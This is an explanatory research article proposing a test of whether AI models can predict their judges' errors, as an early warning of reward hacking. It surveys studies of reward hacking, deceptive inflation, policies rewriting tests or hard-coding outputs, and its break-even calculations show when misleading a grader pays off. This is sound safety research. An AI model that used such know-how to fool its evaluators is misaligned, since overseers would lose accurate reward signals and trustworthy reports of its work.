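# Testing whether an AI model can predict its evaluator's errors, as an early warning of exploitation

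## What the test is meant to warn of

An error-prediction test measures whether an AI model can predict when a particular judge will give a wrong verdict. The judge may be a person or software that scores answers. Developers train many AI models on judges' verdicts, so a model that can predict its judge's errors could earn high scores without doing good work. If this skill appears before training starts to reward its use, a test for it could serve as an early warning.

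In outline, training on verdicts means that a model answers a task, a judge scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. Engineers call this reinforcement learning, and the score is the reward. The model in training is the *policy*. The *judge* can be a human rater, a language model that returns a verdict on request, or a reward model, which is a second network trained on human ratings to produce scores. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) splits the version with a reward model into two jobs. Developers learn a reward function from the user's feedback, hoping that it captures what the user intends, and then train a policy to optimise that function. Any errors in the learned function become part of what the policy is trained to optimise.

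Suppose the task is a word problem about how much a school pays for 24 boxes of paper at $17 each and 13 boxes of pens at $28 each. The policy writes a tidy solution and multiplies correctly to get 408 and 364, but adds them to 762 instead of 772. The judge sees a sound method and two correct products, and accepts the answer. The policy receives full reward, and the next update makes answers like this one slightly more likely.

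That verdict is a *judge error* because it disagrees with the best available ground truth. It is also a *false positive* because the judge accepted a wrong answer. The judge's false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. (Judges also reject good answers, which is harmful too, but those errors reduce the policy's reward.) *Reward hacking* means earning reward in ways that defeat the purpose of the reward. The term hardly fits a single addition mistake, but it does fit a policy whose wrong answers drift, over thousands of updates, towards the kind that this judge accepts.

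A hypothetical example shows how much such a drift can raise acceptance. Suppose the policy solves 70% of its problems and the judge accepts all of those solutions. Half of the remaining 30% have a mistake in the opening line, where the judge misses it 10% of the time. The other half have a mistake in the last sum, where the judge misses it 60% of the time. The judge then accepts 80.5% of all answers. If every mistake moves to the last sum, the judge accepts 88%, although the policy still solves 70% of the problems.

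### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The judge's score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the usual name for what happens when people rely too heavily on a proxy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation makes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy collapse, and distinguishes four kinds. In regressional Goodhart, each score is the true value plus some error, so choosing the highest scores also selects for large upward errors. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches extreme cases where the proxy and goal are no longer related as they were in ordinary cases. In causal Goodhart, the person relying on the proxy breaks its link to the goal by intervening, like a teacher who raises marks without teaching the students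 anything. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals causes the collapse.

Only adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that selects for the proxy's faults. Selecting on the proxy is enough to produce the regressional and extremal kinds, and the causal kind requires only an intervention by the person using the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant regard regressional Goodhart as unavoidable with any inexact measure. So a developer who samples a hundred answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest will select for some of the judge's errors as well as quality, even if the model has no representation of the judge.

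In a simple model of the adversarial case, the regulator's metric is M_R = G_R + X, where G_R is the regulator's goal and X is the gap between the metric and that goal. The agent sees this choice of metric and then selects on M_A = G_A · X, its own goal multiplied by the gap. It collects states where both G_A and X are large, and these are among the states selected when the regulator later selects for high M_R. This works only if the agent knows something about X. An error-prediction test is meant to measure how much a model knows about X for one judge.

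Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a variant closer to training, called the cobra effect after the (possibly apocryphal) story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. The regulator uses an incentive to add the metric to the agent's goal. The agent then changes some cause of high scores that the regulator never observed or assumed was constant. In the word problem, that cause might be tidy layout. All the tidy solutions the judge had seen before may also have had correct sums, but a policy under pressure for reward can produce a tidy solution with incorrect sums.

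### From predicting verdicts to predicting errors

The case for the test starts from the claim that judges don't err at random. Random errors would be less of a concern. In item 20 of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe, Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". If so, the most accurate predictor of human ratings has to predict those errors too. Yudkowsky treats this as a fact about the raters and their world that holds for any kind of learning system.

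If a judge gives the wrong verdict on 8% of items, a predictor that works out the right answer and assumes the judge will agree forecasts the verdict correctly 92% of the time. To do better, it has to predict where the judge errs. That is possible only if the errors cluster, for instance if the judge accepts tidy solutions with a mistake near the end more often than not. On those items, forecasting "accept" is more accurate than forecasting the correct verdict. If the errors are spread evenly and at random over all items, no predictor can expect to beat 92%. Machine judges' errors are probably easier to predict than people's, since a reward model ordinarily returns the same score for the same text every time.

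However, a model can predict the judge's verdict without identifying it as an error. A model with the same blind spot as the judge will correctly predict "accept" for the 762 solution without detecting the mistake. To predict the error, the model has to both work out the sum correctly and predict how the judge will read it.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, drew the underlying distinction in a 2015 essay, *Two Kinds of Generalization*. He imagined two systems that label videos. One predicts what label a human would assign. The other maps between videos and descriptions more or less as a human brain does, and so labels as the human does. They agree on ordinary footage but can disagree on a video that consists of a written offer to pay the viewer $100 for classifying it as an apple. The system that predicts the human may well answer "apple", because the human might take the money,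 while the system that labels as the human does identifies it as text. Christiano argued that the same training data can fit both systems, and that which one a developer ends up with depends on what the search favours. He suggested that a search for short programs would tend towards the system that predicts the human, and a search for small circuits towards the one that labels as the human does.

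For the word problem, one system would work out whether this judge will accept the answer, and the other would work out whether the total is 772. A developer can tell them apart by measuring agreement with the judge on items the judge gets wrong, but not on easy items.

### Whether models learn the rater or the task

It is far from obvious that language models end up as predictors of their raters. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between an invented optimist, Simplicia, and an invented pessimist, Doomimir, offers some real evidence for doubt. Simplicia points out that a network can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, provided the correct label stays slightly more common than the most common wrong one. She asks why biased ratings should then do more than slightly reduce performance. She adds that small networks trained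 on part of the addition table modulo a prime number learn a procedure that gets the rest of the table right, so training data can sometimes determine the intended function.

The result about noisy labels is weaker support than it looks, because it holds only when the correct label is the most common one. The judge errors that matter here are those where the wrong verdict is the usual one. If a judge accepts six in ten solutions that have an error near the end, "accept" is the majority label for those solutions, and a network that learns it has learned the judge's mistake. In the digit experiments, the network also has no effect on which images it is trained on, whereas a policy writes the answers that the judge scores and so can produce more of whatever the judge accepts.

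Doomimir holds that a model trained on ratings will use its picture of a nice person only to work out which outputs get people to press the thumbs-up button. Simplicia objects that this presupposes a goal-directed reasoner already exists inside the network, whereas a language model is itself a model of the world, not an agent that consults one. Doomimir answers that this is true only for now. He expects any system that does powerful cognitive work to search for ways of reaching goals, and since raters make mistakes, he thinks training will favour "playing the training game", which means modelling the process that gives reward instead of adopting the aims behind it. One encouraging case supports Simplicia. A game-playing policy trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand edge kept running right after the coin was moved, but placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent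 of training episodes was enough to fix this. The equivalent for judges would be a modest number of items with known right answers on which the judge goes wrong. That may well work for arithmetic, but such items are much harder to get where the judge's opinion is the best evidence anyone has.

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a conversation between Eli Tyre and John Wentworth, Wentworth expects a capable model to form one concept of what the humans want and another of the rating process. He expects the second to steer the model's behaviour, because wherever the two differ during training, pursuing high ratings is rewarded more. He also notes that Yudkowsky's item 20 describes what follows if a system optimises hard for human ratings, and leaves open whether training produces such a system. Tyre doubts that the concept of the rating process will end up steering behaviour.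 Early in training a model has no clear picture of that process, so simpler notions such as "don't hurt people" get reinforced first and might survive.

Neither man has an experiment to settle the question. Wentworth's argument shows what the reward favours, but not what training will find. In both accounts, though, it matters when the model acquires a good picture of its judge, and one can try to measure that. It was once hard to see how. *Appendices without specific countermeasures* argued that simple near-term experiments could reveal little, because the models of its day lacked the creativity and the awareness of their own situation to play the training game. Predicting where one named judge will go wrong demands less of a model than that.

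### The proposal

A developer chooses a judge, keeps its instructions and the time or computation it may spend on each item constant, and gathers items for which somebody has established the truth by a more reliable method than the judge's. If t(x) is the truth about item x and v(x) is the judge's verdict, the judge errs when v(x) ≠ t(x). The developer shows the model the item and a description of the judge, or perhaps some of the judge's past verdicts, and the model gives a probability that the judge will err on x. The developer then scores these probabilities against the judge's actual verdicts.

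A model can score well at predicting a judge's errors just by recognizing hard problems, where judges err more. The test therefore measures *judge-specific skill*, which is accuracy at predicting this judge's errors beyond what an item's difficulty, its surface features and the judge's average error rate already predict. The developer repeats the measurement on successive models and on checkpoints (saved copies) of the same model during training, keeping the items and the effort to draw out the model's best performance constant. If judge-specific skill passes a level chosen in advance, the developer acts before training continues, for example by repairing the judge or checking more answers independently. Where to set that level depends on how likely the judge must be to accept a wrong answer before giving one raises the model's expected reward.

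The warning is useful only if it comes before the *onset*, the training step at which exploitation of the judge's errors passes some stated level. The interval between the warning and the onset is the *lead time*. No published study appears to have measured a model's skill at predicting the judge's errors before training and then checked whether it forecasts exploitation. The evidence for the proposal is indirect, and much of it concerns related abilities.

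### Ability, disposition and accident

A model that can predict the judge's errors won't necessarily exploit them, and a policy can earn reward for a wrong answer without having fooled its judge. The word problem can illustrate each of these situations.

The test measures a model's ability to predict the judge's errors. A model with this ability, when shown the 762 solution and asked about this judge, predicts that the judge will wrongly accept it. If the same slip is in the opening line, the model predicts that the judge will probably catch it.

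Disposition concerns what the model does with such knowledge when it writes its own answers. A model could predict the judge perfectly on request and still add up the boxes as carefully as it can. This is Wentworth's distinction between having a concept of the rating process and using it to choose answers. *What does it mean for correct operation to rely on transfer learning* makes a related point about systems that learn human values from human behaviour. One can test how well such a system predicts people, but good predictions don't show that it has learned the right values. A high score on an error-prediction test likewise leaves open which concept guides the model's answers. The score therefore doesn't prove bad intent, and frank answers about the judge aren't evidence of good faith.

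A policy can be rewarded for errors by accident, without the ability to predict the judge's mistakes or the disposition to exploit them. If the policy makes an addition error and the judge misses it, the update reinforces whatever produced that answer. This could produce the rise from 80.5% to 88% in the invented figures even if the policy never predicts the judge's errors. Tyre describes how accidental reward can gradually lead to sophisticated deception, as raters penalise the misrepresentations they catch and reward the ones they miss. He adds that replacing the live raters with a reward model fitted to their past ratings doesn't solve the problem, because the policy can learn to game the reward model in the same way.

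The test could give no early warning of this last route, because a run of lucky errors could get exploitation under way while the test score stays flat. The same updates also shape the policy to fit the judge's habits, but the policy may not be able to report those habits when asked. For example, it could learn to put its mistakes in the last line and still do no better than chance at predicting which mistakes the judge will miss.

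## Why error prediction could mark a threshold

A misleading answer raises a model's expected reward only if the judge is likely enough to miss the flaw. In 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued from this that deception might appear quite suddenly as models improve. He defined deception as fooling the supervisor instead of doing the task because fooling the supervisor gets as much reward or more, regardless of the model's intent. His argument also suggests how well a model must predict a judge's errors before a developer should worry.

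### The break-even confidence

Let an ordinary good answer earn reward g. A misleading answer earns u if it goes undetected and c if the judge catches it, where c is less than g and g is less than u. If the chance of going undetected is p, the misleading answer has an expected reward of pu + (1 − p)c. This is more than g when

p > (g − c)/(u − c).

The fraction on the right is the *break-even confidence*. Steinhardt imagined ratings from 1 to 7, with 6 for a typical good answer, 6.5 for an undetected misleading answer and 1 for a misleading answer that the judge catches. The break-even confidence is then 5/5.5, or about 91%. A model does best by never giving misleading answers if they succeed 90% of the time, but by always giving them if they succeed 92% of the time. He concluded that models might not be overtly deceptive until they were already very good at deception.

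Compared with an honest answer, a misleading one loses g − c if it is caught and gains u − g if it isn't, so with Steinhardt's figures the model needs odds of ten to one of escaping detection to break even. With a milder penalty, c = 4, it needs only four to one, and the break-even probability falls to 80%. The break-even also depends on what an honest answer would earn. If a task is so hard that the model's best honest answer earns only 3, with Steinhardt's other figures unchanged, the break-even is 36%. The same model could therefore have reason to mislead on hard tasks but not on easy ones.

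Many judges only accept or reject. An accepted wrong answer then gets the same reward as a right one, and a rejected trick gets the same reward as a rejected honest attempt. The break-even confidence is therefore the chance that the judge would accept the model's honest attempt. If the model can solve a problem one time in six, a trick that works one time in five has a higher expected reward. So the high threshold in Steinhardt's example depends on a judge that penalizes a detected trick much more severely than an ordinary failure.

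### Changing only the prediction

p usually varies from item to item, although so far it has been a single number. For example, a misleading answer might fool the judge 95% of the time on six of ten items and 7.5% of the time on the other four, which averages 60%. A model that can't tell the items apart has to treat each one as a 60% chance. Under Steinhardt's rewards, a misleading answer would then earn it 4.3 on average, compared with 6 for honest work, so it stays honest on all ten.

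A model that can tell the items apart misleads on the six, where its expected reward is 6.225. It answers the other four honestly, because misleading there would earn only about 1.4. Both models face the same judge and the same average fooling rate, and differ only in how well they predict the judge's errors. A developer who measured only that average would see no difference between them.

In this example, the prediction has to be very good but not perfect. Suppose a model sorts the items into those where the judge will miss the problem and those where it will catch it, and places each item correctly 90% of the time. Misleading answers on the items it marks as "miss" then succeed 89% of the time, which is slightly too low for misleading to increase the model's expected reward. At 95% accuracy they succeed 92% of the time, and misleading increases the expected reward on every item marked "miss",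 which is 59% of the total. The lowest accuracy at which misleading is worthwhile is about 93%, but it falls to about 76% if a caught answer earns 4 instead of 1. The same error-prediction score could therefore be harmless under one reward scheme and alarming under another.

The models in these examples differ in their *exploitable share*, the fraction of items on which a model can correctly tell that its chance of fooling the judge is above the break-even confidence. The share is zero for the model that can't tell the ten items apart and 60% for the model that can do so perfectly. It can grow because a model becomes more persuasive, which raises its chances of fooling the judge, or because the model gets better at telling which items have high chances. An error-prediction test is mainly meant to detect the second change. A developer can reduce the share without changing the model by repairing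 the judge on the weak items or by increasing the penalty for caught answers.

### Sudden or gradual onset

Steinhardt expected variation between items to make the jump more gradual. If every item had the same chance of success, a rise from 90% to 92% would take the exploitable share from 0% to 100%. If the chances are instead spread evenly from 20 points below the average to 20 points above it, and the model can predict each one exactly, the share is still zero when the average is 70%, because the best items only reach 90%. The share rises to about 10% at an average of 75% and 23% at an average of 80%. The model can still improve for a long time with no visible effect, but the share then grows gradually. Steinhardt thought that even this more gradual growth could produce nonlinear increases in deception as models and datasets grew.

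There was already some evidence that an agent's behavior can change suddenly as its network grows. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine flawed proxy rewards on agents in four simulated settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. The size of the agents' networks varied by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the setting. True reward fell in five of the nine cases as the networks grew. In four of those the fall was a phase transition, in which the agent switched to a qualitatively different strategy. In one traffic case, for example, agents earned reward for high average speed when the real aim was short commutes. Agents with smaller networks merged the car onto the highway, slightly slowing the cars already there. Agents with larger networks stopped the car before it could merge, so the more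 numerous cars on the main road never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but the average commute got longer.

Pan and colleagues warned that such shifts come with little warning and that extrapolating visible trends won't catch them all. However, their agents had no judge to fool, and the shifts appeared between networks of different sizes rather than during a training run. The experiments make an abrupt start to exploitation plausible, but they don't show that a break-even confidence would cause one.

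Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that the true score follows a smooth curve as a language model is optimised against a proxy. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model to supply the true scores and trained smaller reward models on its labels to serve as proxies. They measured how far optimisation had moved the language model as d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between its output distributions before and after optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the true score followed d(α − βd), where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. This rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls. For reinforcement learning, the formula was d(α − β log d). They chose the best-of-n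 formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues also compared a policy of 6 billion parameters with one of 1.2 billion. True scores peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between proxy and true score was nearly the same. This is evidence against the idea that larger models exploit a proxy through better knowledge of it, at least for models of that period. Gao and colleagues didn't expect their experiments to capture adversarial Goodhart, because they thought the models were too weak for adversarial strategies. They suggested that it might appear with phase changes that break the trends they measured. A smooth average can also hide sudden changes on individual items, as in the example with evenly spread chances.

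Later work has supported the smooth curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and the formula had half the error of a quadratic fit. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proved, under some regularity conditions, that true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation against the proxy gets stronger, but the proof doesn't determine how sharp the turn is.

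Studies in 2026 of when exploitation starts within a single training run gave mixed results. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defined onset as the step where shortcut behaviour and a gap between proxy and true reward emerge together, and found that it varied substantially with the type of bias in the judge. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), cheating began as true reward levelled off in some models and as it dropped in others. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reported three phases on coding tasks where the policy could rewrite the tests: it tried to rewrite them and failed, went back to solving problems legitimately, and later rewrote the tests successfully. This pattern roughly fits the break-even argument for a model whose chance of success starts below the threshold and later passes it. But the same pattern would be expected if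 training simply weakened attempts that failed and strengthened attempts that worked.

### A conjectured threshold in capability

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, propose a different threshold, between gaming an evaluation and degrading it. In their model, an agent divides limited effort among many aspects of quality, only some of which the evaluation measures. They assume the agent acts as if it were maximising a mixture of the measured reward and the developer's true objective. From this and four axioms, they prove that the agent never puts more effort into the unmeasured aspects than the developer's ideal allocation would, and usually puts in less, which leaves the developer worse off. They then add an axiom that tools interact in ways that create new aspects of quality to check. With it, they prove that the share of aspects the evaluation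 covers tends to zero as the agent gets more tools, provided that resources for evaluation grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

In everything described so far, the evaluation stays fixed. Wang and Huang call this the Goodhart regime. In the Campbell regime, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, the agent also puts effort into making its outputs harder to assess. They conjecture that the agent starts doing this only above a critical capability level, B*. They add that just above B*, a more capable agent might leave the developer worse off.

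The conjecture also assumes that the agent can trade productive effort for manipulation, and that the evaluation's effective coverage never rises as the agent becomes more capable, because more capable agents produce more complex outputs. Wang and Huang give a partial argument for the conjecture. When the budget is small, the first units of real work are worth more than manipulation. As the budget grows, real work brings diminishing returns while the benefit of manipulation keeps growing, so manipulation eventually becomes worth more. They acknowledge that they haven't proved the monotonicity condition that a complete proof would need. Without it, the two values could cross several times and there would be no single threshold.

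Wang and Huang's model also includes a function for how much coverage each unit of manipulation removes. An agent that deliberately weighed its options would need to know this function at least roughly, which means knowing the judge's weaknesses. An agent without that knowledge might not manipulate the evaluation even with a budget above B*. However, Wang and Huang require only that the agent behave *as if* it were maximising, so training might produce this behaviour without the agent doing the calculation itself.

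### Exploitation without prediction

If training can do that, exploitation doesn't need a policy that can predict its judge. One existing definition of deception already leaves prediction out. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study human raters who see only part of what happened, such as a log file. Let G(s) be the true return (total reward) from a sequence of events s, and G_obs(s) the return that a rater would expect from what they can see of it. The *overestimation error* is

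E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)).

A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, relative to a truly optimal policy, if it looks better to the rater and has a higher average overestimation error. Lang and colleagues compare a truly optimal policy with one that gets the best possible ratings, and therefore looks better to the rater, but earns less true reward. They prove that, if events fully determine what the rater sees, the second policy must show deceptive inflation, *overjustification* (sacrificing true reward to correct a rater's underestimate) or both.

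In one example from Lang and colleagues, an agent has to install two software packages and can hide error messages. A rater who sees no message about the second package can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failed installation. If the rater seldom suspects hiding, hiding earns the most reward. The researchers calculated the level of suspicion above which the agent does better by installing the package with normal logging, and the trained agents switched at that threshold. Scott Emmons, a co-author, told Daniel Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that the definition deliberately ignores the agent's mental processes and assumes that the agent learns by trial and error.

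Reinforcement learning in general works the same way. In an idealised version, the share x of the policy's answers that are of a given kind changes at a rate proportional to x(r − R), where r is the average reward for that kind of answer and R is the average over all answers. The formula is the same whether or not the model predicted the evaluator's verdict.

In the ten-item example, suppose a policy that doesn't know the judge's weaknesses occasionally gives a misleading answer on each of the ten items. Its misleading answers earn slightly more than honest ones on six items and far less on the other four. If the network can separate the two groups by any feature, training will tend to make misleading answers more common on the six and less common on the four. The policy will end up acting like the model that could predict the judge from the start.

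A model that couldn't yet predict the judge's errors would learn to exploit them slowly. The advantage on the six items is only 0.225 per answer, while individual rewards vary between 1 and 6.5. The average advantage matches its own standard error only after about 28 misleading answers, or about 1,400 samples if one answer in fifty is misleading. A model that could already predict the judge wouldn't need those samples and would avoid the failed attempts on the other four items.

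Selecting among a model's outputs can exploit a judge without any training. In Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiments, the true score fell once n was large enough, even though the policy's weights never changed. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a poor answer has a 2% chance of being drawn but gets the highest proxy score. A developer who drew 100 answers and kept the top-scoring one would pick the poor answer 87% of the time. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, adds that revising a persistent prompt is another way optimisation can exploit an evaluator's mistakes.

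A policy also doesn't seem to need to be more capable than its judge to exploit it. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on school mathematics, mostly against judges at least as large as the policies. The judges accepted more and more answers, but average accuracy on held-out problems rose by at most 0.04 in any of twelve settings. Better judges tended to be less deeply fooled, but there were too few settings for Wang to formally separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of the capability gap between policy and judge.

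### Which exploits need prediction

Trial and error most easily finds exploits that a policy already produces fairly often and can try with little downside. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against judges with known weaknesses. Some of these judges accepted a lone opening brace, or just the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. The paper defines a pattern's *exposure* as the rate at which the starting policy produces it, multiplied by the judge's false-positive rate for it and scaled to the number of answers per training step. This calculation doesn't use any information about what the policy knows about its judge. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate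 in only six of those 12 runs.

But Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on examples. Without this, only 19 of 174,760 responses contained any of them, and the policy exploited nothing within 300 steps, however readily the judge would have accepted the patterns. In the main runs, no planted pattern took off from an exposure below about two rewarded answers per step, and those that did take off had already been rewarded 234 to 804 times. A lower exposure could be enough once another exploit was established. In three further runs with only two planted patterns, the second pattern started at an exposure of 0.89 to 1.46 and still replaced the first by step 300.

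Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to their training algorithm, which scores each answer relative to others on the same problem, so an accepted exploit counts for more when most honest attempts fail. The break-even formula also partly explains the pattern. The policy initially solved about 17% of the hard problems and 76% of the easy ones. One judge accepted the opening brace 63% of the time, so submitting it would beat an honest attempt on the hard problems but not on the easy ones. The formula can't be the full explanation, because another judge accepted one string 90% of the time and the policy still didn't use it on easy problems.

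An exploit's rarity offers little protection when a developer samples enough answers. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on coding problems with visible example tests. At first, the models blatantly hard-coded the expected outputs much less often than they wrote ordinary incorrect code that passed the tests, but hard-coding eventually dominated. More attempts per problem could also make hard-coding set in earlier. Something similar happens without weight updates when a model can remember its earlier attempts. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models often needed several games to discover a hack, but after using it once they almost always used it again.

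Predicting the judge's errors may matter for exploits that are very rare and penalized when caught. For example, a false proof might work only if the flaw is in a step this judge skims, the notation hides it and nothing later contradicts it. Suppose an exploit needs six such choices, and a model writing without a plan makes each one independently one time in ten. The complete exploit then appears about once in a million answers, while each of Lyu and colleagues' runs sampled 76,800. If the judge catches and penalizes incomplete versions, training will suppress them before a complete one appears. A model that can predict the judge's errors could make all six choices deliberately, and would then produce the exploit at a rate that is no longer negligible.

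This depends on the judge catching the incomplete versions. If some of them earn reward, training can build up the full exploit piece by piece, as in Eli Tyre's account of raters who penalise only the misrepresentations they notice. *From Rebound to Remedy* also reports a return to rewriting tests, which is another reason not to assume that early failures will end a strategy.

Recent models may also rely less on blind trial and error. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes agents that reason explicitly about fooling the grader. It also cites Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes include an explicit written rationale. Thaman took this figure to suggest that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving, and a rationale need not include a prediction of the grader's verdict. Still,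 a model that works out what its grader will miss can attempt an exploit it would almost never have produced by chance.

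## Building the test: the judge, the items and the questions

Before asking a model to predict a judge's errors, a developer has to specify the judge, because different judges make different mistakes. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a panel of language models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and every one favoured its own. Judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the rest of the panel did, but the size of this bias varied substantially between judges. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judge models and found that three had a bias related to answer length and one didn't. A model that had learned only a general rule about judges and length would mispredict the fourth. The paper warns that a judge's overall agreement with human preferences can hide such biases.

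### Fixing the judge

The most useful judge to test against is the one that will give the reward in training, with the same settings. For a language model, the settings include the version, the prompt, the rubric (its list of grading criteria), the amount of reasoning it may do and any tools. A judge with a calculator would rarely accept 762 as the total for the school's paper and pens, but the same model without one might. It also matters whether the judge sees answers one at a time or side by side. In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) found that their judge separated good models from bad ones less clearly when it graded each answer alone.

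The software that reads the verdict is also part of the judge. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a program that searched a judge's output for the word CORRECT before searching for INCORRECT. Because INCORRECT contains CORRECT, the program recorded 190 of 200 answers as correct and none as incorrect. The researchers noticed because they had read some of the wrong answers themselves. If a bug like this exists only in the test, it creates judge errors that won't occur in training. But if the same program also computes the training reward, the policy can exploit those errors like any others, and the test should include them.

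A reward model returns a number instead of a verdict, so the developer can count an error whenever the reward model scores a wrong answer above a right answer to the same question. With a human judge, the developer needs to hold constant the time per item, the reference material and the instructions. A pool of raters is a different judge from any one of its members, and so is a reward model fitted to the pool's ratings. A model might predict one careful rater very well and still predict the reward model poorly.

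### Items with a known truth

The test needs items that the judge sometimes gets wrong and that someone else can judge more accurately. Test builders usually get them by giving the people who decide the correct judgments an advantage over the judge, such as expertise, more time or the answer key. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), legal professionals marked language models' attempts at a Polish legal exam, and another language model's grades for the same work differed substantially from theirs. The items where the grades differ are candidates for an error-prediction test.

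*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides datasets that could be used for this test, covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding, the constructed language Lojban and some law. Each dataset pairs questions with long solutions that experts have confirmed as correct or marked as flawed, and most include notes on what the flaw is or where it occurs. One part has 191 correct and 191 flawed solutions to graduate-level science questions. Recchia and colleagues suggest using a weaker model as the judge and a stronger one as the model being supervised. Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model from 2024, was the weakest model they tested on several tasks. A developer could show Llama the solutions without the notes, record its verdicts, and ask a stronger model which flawed solutions Llama accepted.

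An expert's labels can be wrong. On one set of medical questions in *FindTheFlaws*, a single clinician scored 0.55 at separating sound solutions from flawed ones, where 1 is perfect, while the best model scored 0.94. The reference labels came from several clinicians together. A developer who had relied on that one clinician would have recorded many of the clinician's mistakes as judge errors.

A panel of language models would be a cheaper source of ground truth, but it is likely to make many of the same errors as the judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 errors that a different type of automated judge had made with high confidence. The median verdict of three language models gave the same wrong answer on 73 of them. A test that used such a panel as ground truth would have missed those 73 errors, although they are probably among the ones a policy could exploit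 most reliably.

False positives, where the judge accepts a wrong answer, matter most here and seem to be common. *SLMJury* (2026) found that they made up 60–65% of the errors by its three best judges. The set still needs correct solutions, because otherwise the judge (or the model predicting it) could learn to expect a mistake every time. Ideally, it should also include the policy's own wrong answers, since Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that flaws introduced on purpose may differ from those a deceptive model would produce.

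Recording the judge's reasons also helps. GPT-4o was about as good as two other models at telling whether a science solution was flawed, but worse at identifying the flaw. A judge that rejects a flawed solution for the wrong reason is scored as correct on that item, but a slightly different version of the same mistake might fool it.

### Repeating the verdicts

A single verdict per item can't show whether an error is stable. Suppose two judges each give the wrong verdict 20% of the time. One always errs on the same fifth of the items. The other has a 20% chance of erring on every item, independently each time. With one verdict per item, the two look alike. With ten verdicts per item, the first judge is wrong either ten times or not at all, while the second is wrong at least five times on only about 3% of items. A model could in principle predict all of the first judge's errors, but for the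 second judge it could do no better than give every item the same 20% chance of error.

The model should therefore predict the judge's error rate on each item, e(x), estimated from repeated verdicts. A developer who needs more errors might run the judge once and keep the items it got wrong. For the second judge, this would select a fifth of the items and make them look like reliable weaknesses, but the judge would get 80% of them right the next time. To avoid this, the developer should choose items with one set of verdicts and test with a fresh set.

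A machine judge can repeat its verdicts quickly. In the study with the faulty parser, the researchers stored the transcripts and could re-grade them in minutes, with about 1,000 calls to the judge per model. A reward model gives the same text the same score each time, so the developer has to vary something harmless, such as the wording, to see whether the error persists. People are harder to retest because they remember what they said. Giving several people the same instructions avoids this problem, but the results then mix each person's inconsistency with real differences between people.

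### Four ways to ask

In the simplest question, the model sees a finished answer and predicts the judge's verdict. A model that shares the judge's blind spots can do well by grading the answer itself, and language models seem to have many blind spots in common. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, three language models repeated 55.8% of a set of 92 wrong verdicts by another judge, against a baseline of 27.5%.

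In another format, the developer tells the model the truth and then asks whether the judge will err. For the word problem, the developer would say that the total should be 772 and that the mistake is in the last sum. Predicting the error is then the same task as predicting the verdict, and the model's own skill at arithmetic no longer matters.

This separates failure to predict the judge from failure to spot mistakes, which can otherwise produce the same score. Suppose the judge accepts 50 of 100 wrong solutions. One model spots every mistake but can't predict the judge's verdicts, so it guesses. Another predicts every verdict correctly but misses half of the mistakes in both the accepted and the rejected solutions. When it misses a mistake, it assumes that accepting the solution is correct and rejecting it is an error. Asked whether the judge will err, each model is right about 50 times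 in 100. If the developer then tells both models that the solutions are wrong, the second gets all 100 right, while the first still gets about 50.

The developer should also say where the mistake is. Recchia and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model a correct and a flawed solution to each science question, labelled them, and asked it to describe the first error. It agreed with the flawed solution's author about the error only 79% of the time. A model that knows an answer is wrong but places the mistake in the wrong line will mispredict a judge that reads some lines more carefully than others.

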